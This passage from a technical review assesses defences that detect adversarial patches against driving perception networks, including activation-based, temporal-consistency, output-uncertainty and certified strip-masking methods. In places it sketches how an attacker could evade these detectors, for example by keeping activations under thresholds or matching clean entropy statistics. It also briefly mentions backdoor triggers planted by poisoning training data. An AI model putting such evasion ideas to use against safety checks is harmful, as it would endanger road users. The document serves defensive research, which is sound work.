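Each alarm also slows processing. Z-Mask uses deep layers, and by the time the image reaches them, the patch has already affected the features around it, so the network has to start again from the masked image. Rossolini found that when Z-Mask raises an alarm, a frame takes about twice as long to process as it does without a defence, and only slightly longer when there is no alarm. He plotted the times but did not state them. If the network needs 25 milliseconds, an alarm brings the total to about 50, which is too slow for a camera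 that takes 30 frames per second. False alarms on 1% of frames would raise the average time by only about 1%, but the car's computer would still need spare capacity for a second pass on any frame. The same researchers later developed a faster method that reuses information from earlier video frames.

### Many thresholds in place of one

Z-Mask still depends on statistics from clean images and a few fixed thresholds. An attacker who knows a threshold can keep the patch's activations just below it, and a new camera can shift the activations relative to it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) therefore examines how the pattern of large activations changes as the threshold rises.

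SpaNN adds up the channels of the network's first convolutional layer to get a single map. It then marks the positions whose value is at least a fraction β of the highest value in that map. By default it uses 20 fractions, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For each one, a standard clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups adjacent marked positions and discards those too isolated to form a cluster. SpaNN records four numbers:

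- how many positions exceed the threshold
- how many clusters they form
- the average distance between points in the same cluster
- how much that distance varies from cluster to cluster

Across the 20 thresholds, these numbers form four curves. A small neural network, trained on clean and patched images, takes the curves as input and returns a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the highest value in a clean image is 10 and the positions on a building have a value of 6. The building stays marked until β passes 0.6. If a patch raises the highest value to 20, the building stays marked only until β passes 0.3, and at higher thresholds only the compact area of the patch remains. Byrd Victorica and colleagues observed this pattern in their data, where the number of marked positions fell at lower thresholds in patched images than in clean ones.

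SpaNN compares each activation with the maximum in the same image, so multiplying all activations by 1.1 does not change its result. In the earlier example of a camera with stronger contrast, the same change could double FPDA's average score on clean images. A new camera does more than multiply activations by a constant, so it can still affect SpaNN, but SpaNN should be less sensitive than FPDA to the stronger contrast.

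Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on object detection with YOLOv2 and on image classification with ResNet-50, but not on segmentation. For object detection, they placed the patches on the objects, and a single patch covered 20% of the object's bounding box. The table gives the share of correct decisions on images whose patches changed the network's output and on the clean versions of those images. Themis is another patch detector, which tests whether covering a suspicious area changes the output, and NAPGuard is an object detector trained to recognise patches.

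| Images | Patches | SpaNN | Themis | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA Person (object detection) | 1 per object | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| INRIA Person (object detection) | 2 per object | 95% | 93% | 70% |
| Pascal VOC (object detection) | 1 per object | 86% | 80% | 57% |
| Pascal VOC (object detection) | 2 per object | 91% | 84% | 65% |
| ImageNet (classification) | 1 | 97% | 98% | 70% |
| ImageNet (classification) | 2 | 97% | 64% | 76% |
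| ImageNet (classification) | 4 | 97% | 58% | 89% |

SpaNN works about as well with several patches as with one, even though its training images never contained more than one patch per object or image. This matters because splitting the same area into two patches often harmed segmentation networks more than using one large patch.

These percentages combine missed patches and false alarms. Byrd Victorica and colleagues describe the false alarm rate on INRIA as very low, but they show it only in a plot. The test sets contain as many clean images as patched ones, so for a single patch on INRIA, the false alarm rate and the share of missed patches must add up to about 20%. If 1% of clean images set off the alarm, SpaNN caught about 81% of the patches. On Pascal VOC, the same false alarm rate would mean catching about 73%. The INRIA figure is based on few images, since the patch changed the output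 in only 66 of the 288 test images (23%).

SpaNN was just as good at detecting patches that did not change the output, with 92% correct decisions on INRIA compared with 82% for Themis. This could help a car if the alarm went off before the patch was close enough to do harm, which did not happen in the poster trial with FPDA.

The defence-aware test is less convincing. Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to both deceive YOLOv2 and lower SpaNN's score, and found that the patches lost their effect on YOLOv2 faster than SpaNN's detection rate fell. However, thresholding and clustering give the attacker almost no gradient to follow. An attacker could replace these steps with smooth approximations during the optimisation, but the paper describes no such attempt.

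SpaNN also has to be retrained for each new setting. One variant trains on random inputs instead of patches. It was tested with 20 thresholds on a patch design that had been used to train standard SpaNN. The variant made the correct decision 96% of the time on INRIA, compared with 98% for standard SpaNN, and 84% of the time on Pascal VOC, compared with 96%.

SpaNN's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of thresholds, and ten thresholds gave nearly the same accuracy as 20. Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured the times on an NVIDIA T4, a less powerful processor than the A100s used for Z-Mask, and also reported them only in a plot. With ten thresholds or fewer, SpaNN was close to Themis and NAPGuard in speed. Clean images took slightly longer than patched ones, which is a disadvantage for driving because nearly every frame is clean.

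Applying SpaNN to a driving network would probably be slower still. If the first layer halves the width and height of a Cityscapes image, its map has about 524,000 positions, and SpaNN has to cluster the marked ones again for every threshold. The first layer also may not contain enough evidence. SpaNN starts from the same kind of channel sum that failed to reveal patches when Rossolini applied a single threshold to it, although SpaNN's curves contain more information. SpaNN also only raises an alarm, but the SpaNN paper suggests that the clusters could help locate and remove a patch.

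## Using successive video frames

A billboard stays in view for several seconds, so a detector that treats each frame as a new image has to find the same patch dozens of times. Z-Mask also runs the network twice on each frame. Rossolini and colleagues designed Adversarial-Channel Attention Tracing (ACAT) to avoid most of this work by reusing what Z-Mask finds in one frame. Other researchers use video to detect the patch itself, by checking whether the network's output changes implausibly between frames.

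### How ACAT follows a patch

ACAT starts once Z-Mask has raised an alarm and produced a mask. It reads an early layer of the network and compares each channel's average activation inside the mask with its average outside:

$$d_c = \bar{v}_c^{\,\text{in}} - \bar{v}_c^{\,\text{out}}$$

It sets negative differences to zero and rescales the others to weights $w_c$ between 0 and 1. In the next frame, it uses these weights to combine all the channels into one heatmap:

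$$H_{i,j} = \sum_c w_c^2\, v_{c,i,j}$$

Squaring the weights suppresses channels that respond only slightly more to the patch than to the rest of the scene. The table shows an invented layer with three channels.

| Channel | Average inside the mask | Average outside | Weight | Next frame, at the patch | Next frame, at a shop window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
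| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A plain sum of the channels is 4.1 at the patch and 4.7 at the shop window, so any threshold low enough to flag the patch also flags the window. The weighted sum is 2.27 at the patch and 0.56 at the window, so a threshold between those values can separate the two.

ACAT smooths the heatmap, sets the activations to zero wherever the heatmap exceeds a threshold, and runs the remaining layers of the network. It does not need Z-Mask's second pass because the patch has hardly affected its surroundings in an early layer. ACAT then recomputes the weights from the new mask for the next frame.

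The threshold also has to change from frame to frame, because the scale of the heatmap depends on the weights. It is the highest heatmap value outside the patch in the previous frame, plus a safety margin. The paper's formula, which Rossolini repeats in his thesis, uses the highest value inside the patch instead. This must be a mistake, since hardly anything in the next frame would exceed that threshold.

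### Masking quality and time per frame

To test video, Rossolini and colleagues added digital patches to three Cityscapes sequences. Each patch drifted smoothly across the picture, moving at most 25 pixels horizontally per frame, and its size varied by 30% either way. The patches were optimised partly to keep activations low, which made them somewhat less damaging. When ACAT started from the patch's true outline, the intersection over union between its mask and the patch was 0.92 on BiSeNet and 0.86 on DDRNet. Z-Mask alone reached between 0.66 and 0.75. ACAT also beat Z-Mask when it started from Z-Mask's own masks, even when it updated its weights only occasionally. Rossolini and colleagues attribute this partly to the rather static scenes in the videos.

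The overlap depends heavily on the choice of layer. On DDRNet, it fell from 0.86 in a layer with a 128×256 map to about 0.5 in one with a 32×64 map, where the mask spread well beyond the patch.

They also used the nine simulated billboard scenes, with 50 images each. The images are separate views rather than video, so ACAT kept its initial weights until it had to restart. The table gives the change in mIoU caused by the patch, averaged over the nine scenes.

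| Defence | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.061 | −0.032 |
| Z-Mask | −0.039 | −0.027 |
| ACAT, started by Z-Mask | −0.036 | −0.017 |
| ACAT, started from the true outline | −0.020 | −0.007 |

When ACAT starts from the patch's true outline, it outperforms the other methods almost as consistently as Rossolini and colleagues claim. When it started from Z-Mask's mask, as it would have to in a car, it beat Z-Mask in 12 of the 18 combinations of scene and network and did worse in five. At the eighth billboard, the patch lowered BiSeNet's mIoU by 0.029 without a defence and by 0.059 with ACAT starting from Z-Mask's mask. Starting from the true outline reduced the loss to 0.006, so the poor starting mask caused the larger loss. A mask in the wrong place makes ACAT give weight to the wrong channels and then cover the wrong parts of later images.

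If the mask shrinks below a minimum size, ACAT stops, leaves that frame unmasked and returns to Z-Mask for the next one. For DDRNet at the seventh billboard, the paper reports 33 restarts in 50 images. Each restart uses two images under the published procedure, so 33 would not fit in 50, and the experiment must have handled restarts differently. With so many restarts, ACAT could not have saved much time there.

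ACAT's running times, like Z-Mask's, appear only in a plot. While ACAT tracks a patch, it needs one pass through the network per frame plus a small overhead, where Z-Mask would need two passes. Suppose a pass takes 25 milliseconds and a billboard sets off the alarm in 60 successive frames. Z-Mask would need about 3 seconds of computing time for those frames, and ACAT slightly more than 1.5. ACAT still needs two passes for the first frame, so one frame per patch may be late. On streets without patches, ACAT saves no time because only Z-Mask is running.

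Rossolini and colleagues report no detection rate or false alarm rate for ACAT. Z-Mask raises the initial alarms, but ACAT could make a false one last longer. If Z-Mask wrongly covers a shop window, ACAT gives weight to the channels that respond to the window and may keep covering it in later frames. Z-Mask could correct the mistake, but it does not run while ACAT is tracking something. An attacker might exploit this with two patches that act through different channels, so that the second goes unnoticed while ACAT tracks the first. The published tests used only one patch at a time.

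### Comparing each frame with an earlier one

Cars do not normally vanish from the road within half a second, so if a network suddenly stops finding them, a patch may have come into view. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents a defence based on this idea, which is known as temporal consistency. The defence, ADAV (Adversarial Defense for Autonomous Vehicles), protects the object detector YOLOv5s from patches that make its bounding boxes disappear.

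For every frame, YOLOv5s produces 25,200 candidate boxes with confidence values and later discards most of them. ADAV computes the mean squared difference between this full output and the output from half a second earlier. The difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames (standard deviation 6.2) and 46.9 when one of the two contained a patch (standard deviation 4.7).

If the difference stays below a threshold, ADAV accepts the output. Otherwise it starts a slower search for the patch:

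1. It computes how strongly each pixel of the current frame contributes to the difference, using the gradient.
2. It adds up these contributions in overlapping squares of 20×20 pixels.
3. It covers every square whose total is unusually high for that image with a neutral colour, then runs the detector again.

ADAV keeps the outputs from the last half second in a queue for later comparisons. After an alarm, it stores the output for the covered image, so that the patch does not affect those comparisons.

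### ADAV's errors and speed

Mu tested ADAV on 100 dashcam videos from the BDD100K collection and on copies with a patch added, 240,000 frames in all. The patch appeared at a random moment between one and ten seconds into the video, then moved and changed size. At its original size, it covered 9.8% of the image, slightly more than the largest single patch in the Cityscapes experiments. ADAV flagged 95% of frames in which the patch was at least about 80% of its original scale, but only 52% of frames with a smaller patch.

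The paper does not state a false alarm rate, but its published accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and detection rate imply a rate of about 19% of clean frames for both groups of patches. At 30 frames per second, the first stage would raise nearly six false alarms per second.

This is far worse than expected from the averages for pairs of frames. If the differences followed bell curves, a threshold of about 38 would miss 2.5% of patches and flag 2.5% of clean frames. The way Mu tuned the threshold may explain part of the gap. He chose the setting that best balanced accuracy on clean and patched images, weighting both equally, although almost all the images a car processes are clean.

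Mu argues that false alarms matter little because the second stage may find nothing suspicious and leave the image unchanged. The accuracy scores partly support him. YOLOv5s scored 0.46 (where 1 is perfect) on clean videos without a defence and 0.44 with ADAV. On patched videos, ADAV raised the score from 0.22 to 0.36.

False alarms still slow ADAV down. On an NVIDIA T4, the undefended network processed 63 frames per second, while ADAV processed 56 on clean videos and 20 on patched ones. At 20 frames per second, each frame takes 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The speed of 56 on clean videos is hard to reconcile with the false alarm rate. If the 19% of clean frames that raised false alarms took 50 milliseconds each and the rest took 16, the average speed would be about 45 frames per second. Averaging the two speeds instead of the two times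 gives 55, which may be how the published figure was calculated.

### Sudden harmless changes

When a car drives out of a tunnel, the output can change sharply although no patch is present. ADAV relies on its second stage to handle such cases. This stage covers a square only if its total exceeds a limit, which is the image's median total plus a multiple of the interquartile range. Suppose the multiple is 5. With a median of 10 and an interquartile range of 4, the limit is 30. If a change in lighting raises the median to 25 and the range to 10, the limit rises to 75, and a square with a total of 60 stays visible.

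This protection works only if the change affects the whole image. A lorry that pulls out of a side street also changes the output suddenly, but only in one place. If the squares over the lorry each total 60 while those in the rest of the image stay near 10, ADAV covers part of the lorry just when detecting it matters most. Mu did not test sudden changes separately, so it is unclear how often this happens.

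### Patches already in view and patches that enter slowly

Comparing a frame with earlier ones works only if the earlier frames are clean. ADAV assumes that the first half second of video contains no patch, or that another method has cleaned it. If a parked car starts up opposite an adversarial poster, the reference already lacks the objects that the poster suppresses, so the poster causes no inconsistency. The alarm may go off only when the poster leaves the view and the objects reappear. ADAV could then cover the objects that the detector has just recovered.

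A missed patch causes the same problem, because its output enters the queue as a clean reference. This is dangerous when the patch's effect grows gradually as a car approaches. In Mu's measurements, a patch that appeared between two frames raised the average difference by 21.4. If its effect instead built up evenly over one second, half of the change would fall within any half second. Because ADAV squares the differences, the increase would be only a quarter as large, about 5.4, which is less than the standard deviation between clean frames. If the effect built up over three seconds, the increase would be 0.6. A car at 50 km/h takes about that long to go from 60 metres to 20 metres from a billboard. The patch in Mu's videos appeared abruptly, which should make it easier to detect.

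ACAT does not have this weakness, because Z-Mask processes each frame on its own and can detect a patch in the first one. But ACAT does not help find a distant patch earlier, since it starts only after Z-Mask has detected something.

*AdROD* (2026), a defence for object detectors, extends the comparison further back in time to catch objects that disappear during an approach. It tracks each detected object with a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting where a moving object will be next. If an object disappears abruptly, the filter continues to predict its path for a fixed number of frames. If the object is still missing after that, a stronger set of detectors takes over. The test patches on stop signs did not work from a distance, so the detector found the signs before the patches could hide them. An object hidden from the start is never tracked, so it remains unprotected. Ordinary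 flicker in the detector's output can also trigger the defence.

### Camera motion and occlusion

ADAV compares outputs without correcting for the car's own movement. If a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide turns at 30 degrees per second, the scene shifts by roughly 200 pixels in half a second. Every box then moves, so the difference between outputs rises even without a patch. A shorter interval would reduce this error but also make slow changes harder to notice.

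ACAT searches the whole heatmap in every frame and does not use the patch's previous position, so a fast turn alone does not make it lose the patch. Motion blur could still weaken the channels it relies on. The Cityscapes test provides little evidence on either point, because the digital patches moved smoothly and stayed sharp.

If a bus occludes a billboard, ACAT's mask shrinks and tracking may stop. When the billboard reappears, Z-Mask has to find it again with another double pass. The bus causes a different problem for ADAV by hiding cars that the detector found half a second earlier. A driving system would need depth measurements or tracks of individual objects to tell a hidden car from a suppressed one.

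### Applying temporal consistency to segmentation

Mu did not design ADAV for segmentation, so it would have to compare pixel labels instead of boxes. The earlier labels must first be moved to where the same surfaces appear in the current frame. This can be done with optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames. *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric* uses such a comparison to measure how stable segmentation is over time, and proposes the measure as a monitor that runs in the vehicle.

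False alarms would be a serious difficulty. *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss* notes that segmentation labels are often unstable between consecutive frames even without an attack. Optical flow adds errors, particularly around thin objects and at the edges of moving ones. *Efficient Video Semantic Segmentation with Labels Propagation and Refinement* (2020) finds unreliable pixels by following the flow forward and back and checking whether each pixel returns to its starting point. A detector could ignore those pixels, but it would also ignore many poles and the outlines of pedestrians.

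The comparison would also have to be local. A patch that hides objects from YOLOv5s can remove every box in the scene, whereas patches in segmentation networks mostly change labels nearby. Suppose 5% of labels normally change between frames, and a patch changes another 2% of the image in one corner. The overall figure rises only to 7%, which could be mistaken for ordinary flicker. In a window that covers 4% of the image and contains all of the damage, about half of the labels change. Checking many windows makes the damage visible but also gives harmless changes more chances to trigger the alarm. The thresholds would need new calibration on clean video, and the gradient search would have to handle two million pixels per frame.

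*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) detects attacks by using optical flow to reconstruct the current frame from earlier ones, running the segmentation network on both the real and reconstructed frames, and comparing the results. The AUC was 1 in every segmentation test, even when the earlier frames were also under attack. This result may not apply to printed patches, because the attacks tested were faint patterns spread over the whole image and computed separately for each frame. Slight errors in the reconstruction probably destroy such patterns. A printed patch is part of the scene, so it also appears in the reconstruction, and its maker has usually optimised it to survive small shifts and distortions. The network could therefore give both frames the same wrong labels. The reported detection time is 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, which at best uses almost all the time between frames at 30 per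 second.

Errors caused by a patch can persist across frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested driving systems that combine camera images with a language model. The systems' failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, so a filter that accepts any result on which three to five frames agree would accept the errors too.

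As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a temporal consistency check tested against patches in semantic segmentation. The nearest recent work covers other attacks or other tasks. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compare two successive frames from three overlapping cameras. The network recognises blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. All of these disturb the camera or its images, which a poster does not. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of an object detector with that of a network that outlines individual objects. Such a check can use a single frame, so it does not need earlier frames without a patch. However, the car has to run both networks, and the check would miss a patch that fools them in the same way.

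## Detecting attacks from the uncertainty of the segmentation output

A segmentation network's class probabilities indicate how certain its labels are. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) uses these probabilities to detect attacks, based on the observation that predictions in attacked regions are often uncertain. The method needs only a single frame and no access to the network's internal layers. However, it can miss a patch that makes the network confidently wrong, and it can raise a false alarm when a harmless scene makes the network uncertain.

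### Measuring the uncertainty of a pixel

Let $p_j$ be the probability of class $j$ at one pixel, $p_{(1)}$ the highest of these probabilities and $p_{(2)}$ the second highest. Maag and Fischer compute three measures:

$$E = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad V = 1 - p_{(1)}, \qquad M = 1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}$$

The entropy $E$ is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely (2.94 for 19 classes, with natural logarithms). The variation ratio $V$ is the total probability of all classes except the most likely one. The probability margin $M$ approaches 1 as the second-highest probability approaches the highest. The table shows three invented pixels for a network with three classes.

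| Pixel | Road | Pavement | Pedestrian | $E$ | $V$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Edge of the road | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian mistaken for road | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows are identical, because none of the measures depends on whether the label is right.

### From pixels to an alarm

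Maag and Fischer average each measure over the image and add the average probability of each class. For Cityscapes, this gives 22 numbers per image. A classifier turns them into a probability that the image is clean, and the alarm goes off if this probability is below a threshold. They compared four detectors:

- **Entropy** applies a threshold to the average entropy alone.
- **The one-class support vector machine** learns a boundary around the features of clean images and flags anything outside it.
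- **Ellipse** does the same but assumes that the clean features follow a Gaussian distribution.
- **CrossA** is a logistic regression trained on clean images and on images from one attack, then tested on other attacks.

Only CrossA needs attacked images for training.

Averaging discards the location of the uncertainty, just as FPDA's sum discards the location of large activations. If a patch raises the entropy from 0.15 to 1.0 over 5% of an image, the average rises only to 0.19. A slight haze that adds 0.04 everywhere raises the average by the same amount.

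After segmentation, the detector adds one pass over the class probabilities and one light classification. Maag and Fischer give no running times. A full-size Cityscapes frame has about 40 million class probabilities, nearly five times as many values as FPDA reads in a layer with 256 channels on a 128×256 grid. If a network computes its class scores on a coarser grid and then enlarges them, the detector could be adapted to do less computation. The detector also works with a network that a supplier delivers as a sealed component, and it requires no search for a suitable layer.

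### Results for pixel noise

Most of the attacks Maag and Fischer tested change every pixel slightly. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step along the gradient, and its iterative version takes several. Both can be used to cause any error or to push the prediction towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Of two other attacks, one makes the network output the segmentation of a different scene, and the other removes all pedestrians from the segmentation.

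The 2023 version of the paper gives detailed figures for DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The table shows the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%. The gradient attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The last column gives CrossA's accuracy on clean and attacked images at the best threshold for each attack.

| Attack | Entropy | One-class SVM | Ellipse | CrossA | CrossA, best accuracy |
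|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, any error | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.2% | 32.1% | 70.4% |
| One step, least likely class | 50.0% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 69.0% | 84.9% |
| Several steps, any error | 6.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 69.2% | 82.8% |
| Several steps, least likely class | 91.3% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Segmentation of another scene | 76.7% | 79.9% | 31.8% | 84.9% | 93.7% |

In the third row, the attack mislabeled 75% of all pixels, yet the three detectors trained on clean images did little better than chance. CrossA used the same features as the support vector machine and the ellipse, so its advantage probably comes from training on attacked images.

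Maag and Fischer present most of their Cityscapes results in plots. CrossA reached 96.9% accuracy against the attack that erases pedestrians from DeepLabv3+'s output, although this attack changes few labels.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to more kinds of noise and to five networks on Cityscapes, including two transformers. It also tried a small neural network that takes the whole entropy map as input, which preserves the locations. The average accuracy at the best threshold was 89.4%. At that accuracy, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks add up to about 21%.

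How much it helped to train on attacked images depended on the network. CrossA clearly did best on the transformers, but on DDRNet the detectors trained only on clean images beat both CrossA and the small neural network. Maag and colleagues conclude that, on DDRNet, the attack used for training gave the classifiers little information about the other attacks.

### Results for patches

Maag and Fischer tested one patch attack, using the code published by Nesti and colleagues, on DDRNet and BiSeNet. They trained CrossA on DeepLabv3+ for use on DDRNet, and on HRNet for use on BiSeNet, because the networks in each pair have a similar mIoU. This is a weak reason. Two networks can be equally accurate but differ in how confident they usually are, so a threshold that suits one may be too high or too low for the other.

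The patch results appear only in plots, which list DDRNet under DeepLabv3+ and BiSeNet under HRNet. Detection was clearly worse on DDRNet. Maag and Fischer attribute this to the patch's weaker effect on DDRNet, where the share of wrong pixels was 36 percentage points lower than on BiSeNet.

FPDA, by contrast, perfectly separated clean images from images with ordinary digital patches on both networks. The comparison is not exact, because Maag and Fischer halved the width and height of the images and may have used patches of a different relative size. Still, the results suggest that internal activations are better evidence of a patch than output uncertainty is.

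Part of the uncertainty may also come from the patch being an object in the scene. In DDRNet's entropy map for one patched image, the uncertainty was higher overall, especially along the patch's edges. The output of segmentation networks is often uncertain at the edges of harmless objects too. Maag and Fischer did not test randomly coloured patches, which would have shown how much an ordinary poster raises the entropy.

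The 2024 paper by Maag and colleagues describes patch attacks but does not test any. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published another test of an output-uncertainty detector against patches in segmentation.

### Confident errors

An attack that keeps increasing the usual loss eventually makes the network more certain. For one pixel, this loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Suppose only two classes compete for the pixel:

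| Probability of the correct class | Probability of the wrong class | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

The entropy peaks where the label flips and then falls as the loss continues to grow. An attack that stops near the flip is easy to detect, but a stronger one may make the network assign the wrong label as high a probability as it had assigned the right one.

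The iterative attack that aims for any error behaved in this way. On Pascal VOC, raising its strength from 4 to 8 increased the share of wrong pixels from 57% to 75%, while the AUC of the average entropy fell from 0.70 to 0.50. At strength 16, the AUC rose to 0.65, possibly because the entropy had dropped far enough below its clean level to be unusually low. Maag and Fischer saw such a drop in their example images, where the network predicted only a few classes in large areas and was unsure only at their borders. A detector therefore has to treat unusually low entropy as suspicious too.

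In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in SegFormer on Cityscapes. Average entropy detected the one-step attack with an AUC of 0.957. For noise that steers the output towards a segmentation chosen by the attacker, the AUC was 0.450, so attacked images tended to have slightly lower entropy than clean ones. Maag and Fischer detected this kind of attack much better on Pascal VOC, but they used stronger noise and a different network.

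Görnhardt and colleagues also tested Maag and Fischer's approach, with a classifier trained on the one-step attack. Its AUC was 0.748 across all disturbances and strengths combined, compared with 0.716 for average entropy. They report that the classifier generalised poorly to attacks unlike the one it was trained on.

Their own method detects attacks from contradictions in the output rather than low confidence. The network represents each class by a string of bits, and any two classes differ in half of them. It predicts each bit separately, so the predicted bits may not fit any valid set of class probabilities. A decoder converts the bits into raw class scores and finds the nearest valid probabilities. The distance between the scores and these probabilities measures the contradiction.

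Suppose the raw scores for three classes are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The nearest valid probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the corrections add up to 0.3. Another pixel whose raw scores are already 0.6, 0.4 and 0 needs no correction. Both pixels have the same entropy, but only the first contains a contradiction.

One version of the detector learns from clean images how large the correction usually is at each level of confidence, then counts the pixels where it is unusually large. It raised the AUC from 0.450 to 0.759 against the noise that steers the output, and reached 0.802 across all disturbances. It adds less than 2% to SegFormer's computation. A carmaker has to retrain the segmentation network to use the bits, and retraining lowered mIoU by about 0.02 on BDD100K. Görnhardt and colleagues did not test patches, so it is unknown whether a confident error caused by a patch would leave such contradictions.

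*Poisoning the Pixels (2026)* provides indirect evidence that entropy can miss local triggers. It studies backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data so that a certain trigger later causes a chosen error. It reports an attempt to detect these triggers by adding noise to each image and measuring the entropy of the new predictions, but the entropy values for 250 clean and 250 triggered images overlapped heavily. The evidence is indirect because, unlike an adversarial patch, a backdoor relies on training the network to make the error.

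### Uncertainty without an attack

A segmentation network can be unsure for many reasons other than an attack. As Maag and Fischer note, researchers already use simple measures of the network's output to find objects that were absent from its training data. An overturned trailer or an unusual animal could therefore set off the alarm. A driving system should detect both without classifying them as attacks.

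Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, expect extreme lighting to raise uncertainty as well. Maag and Fischer took all their clean street images from Cityscapes and did not measure false alarms at night or in rain. At the same threshold, the false alarm rate could therefore be much higher than 5% at night, as it could for activation detectors.

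Görnhardt and colleagues added harmless random noise to clean images and treated it as something the detector should find. The average entropy separated noisy from clean images with an AUC of 0.63 for Gaussian noise and 0.62 for scattered black and white pixels. For a detector meant to find only attacks, every alarm on these noisy images would be false. The effect is moderate, but a sensor in poor light can produce noise in every frame.

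They also tested their detectors on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting than Cityscapes. With DeepLabv3+, the version that averages the corrections had an AUC of 0.80 on Cityscapes and 0.71 on BDD100K. With SegFormer, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.70. Greater variety among clean images would explain such a drop, but the networks were also much less accurate on BDD100K, with an mIoU of about 0.57, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 on Cityscapes.

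### An attacker who knows about the detector

Maag and Fischer allow the attacker full access to the segmentation network but assume that the detector stays secret or that nobody attacks it. They did not test an attack designed to evade the detector. Secrecy probably offers little protection, because the attacker can compute the same features from the network's output. Even without knowing the classifier's weights, the attacker could add a term to the loss that keeps the average entropy and class probabilities close to those of clean images.

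Attacks of this kind have worked on image classifiers. Ledda and colleagues describe an uncertainty-based detector that caught 96% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. A later attack evaded it 98% of the time, but had to change the images a great deal. For segmentation, Ledda and colleagues found it hard to lower the uncertainty at the edges of objects, so they designed an attack that removes the edges by pushing every pixel towards the same class. Such an output would be easy to recognise from its average class probabilities, which Maag and Fischer's classifiers also use.

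A patch on a billboard would have to keep all these averages normal in many different scenes, which may be difficult. But it would not have to do less damage to achieve this, because a network can be completely confident in an entirely wrong segmentation. By contrast, when Rossolini and colleagues attacked FPDA, the more damaging attacks were also easier to detect. No one appears to have run the corresponding experiment with patches against a detector that uses output uncertainty.

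## Slower checks that confirm or rule out a patch

A check that runs only on suspicious frames can take longer than a detector that runs on every camera frame, which has only a few milliseconds. The check can hide different parts of the image and compare the results, repaint a suspicious area, or test whether the area belongs in the scene.

### Certified detection with hidden strips

A patch has no effect on a network that cannot see it. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, built a certified detector on this fact. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, has four steps:

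1. It copies the image many times and hides a different vertical strip in each copy.
2. An inpainting network, which fills in missing parts of pictures, reconstructs each hidden strip from its surroundings.
3. The segmentation network labels the original image and all the reconstructed copies.
4. A pixel passes if it has the same label in every version. Otherwise it raises an alert.

When Yatsura and colleagues left the strips black instead of reconstructing them, the network treated the strips as objects, and the share of pixels with a correct, certified label fell from 63% to 21%.

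Any patch up to a chosen size must fit entirely inside at least one strip. If the patch is $w$ pixels wide and the strips are $W$ pixels wide, each strip can start up to $W - w + 1$ pixels after the previous one. A square patch that fills 1% of a Cityscapes frame measures about 145×145 pixels. Strips of that width would require 1,904 copies of the 2,048-pixel-wide frame, but strips 240 pixels wide require only 20. Yatsura and colleagues also illustrate their method with 20 masks. Halving the number to 10 would require strips 335 pixels wide, so the inpainting network would have to reconstruct more of each copy.

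To prove this, suppose a pixel passes in the clean image and an attacker then adds a patch. One strip hides the patch completely, so the copy with that strip is identical with and without the patch, and the pixel gets the same label in both cases. Because the pixel passed in the clean image, this label is also its original one. If the pixel passes again in the patched image, it must have the same label there too. The patch therefore either leaves the label unchanged or causes an alert at that pixel, whatever the patch's pattern and however much the attacker knows.

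### Pixels without a guarantee

The proof covers only pixels that pass in the clean image. If one strip hides both an adversarial poster and a pedestrian standing directly below it, the inpainting network has only the road on either side to work from, so it fills the strip with road.

| Version of the image | Pedestrian's label, clean image | Pedestrian's label, patched image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Pedestrian | Road |
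| Strip elsewhere | Pedestrian | Road |
| Strip over the pedestrian and the poster | Road | Road |
| Result | Alert | No alert |

The clean image causes a false alert at the pedestrian. When the patch makes the network miss the pedestrian in all the other versions too, the labels all agree and the alert disappears.

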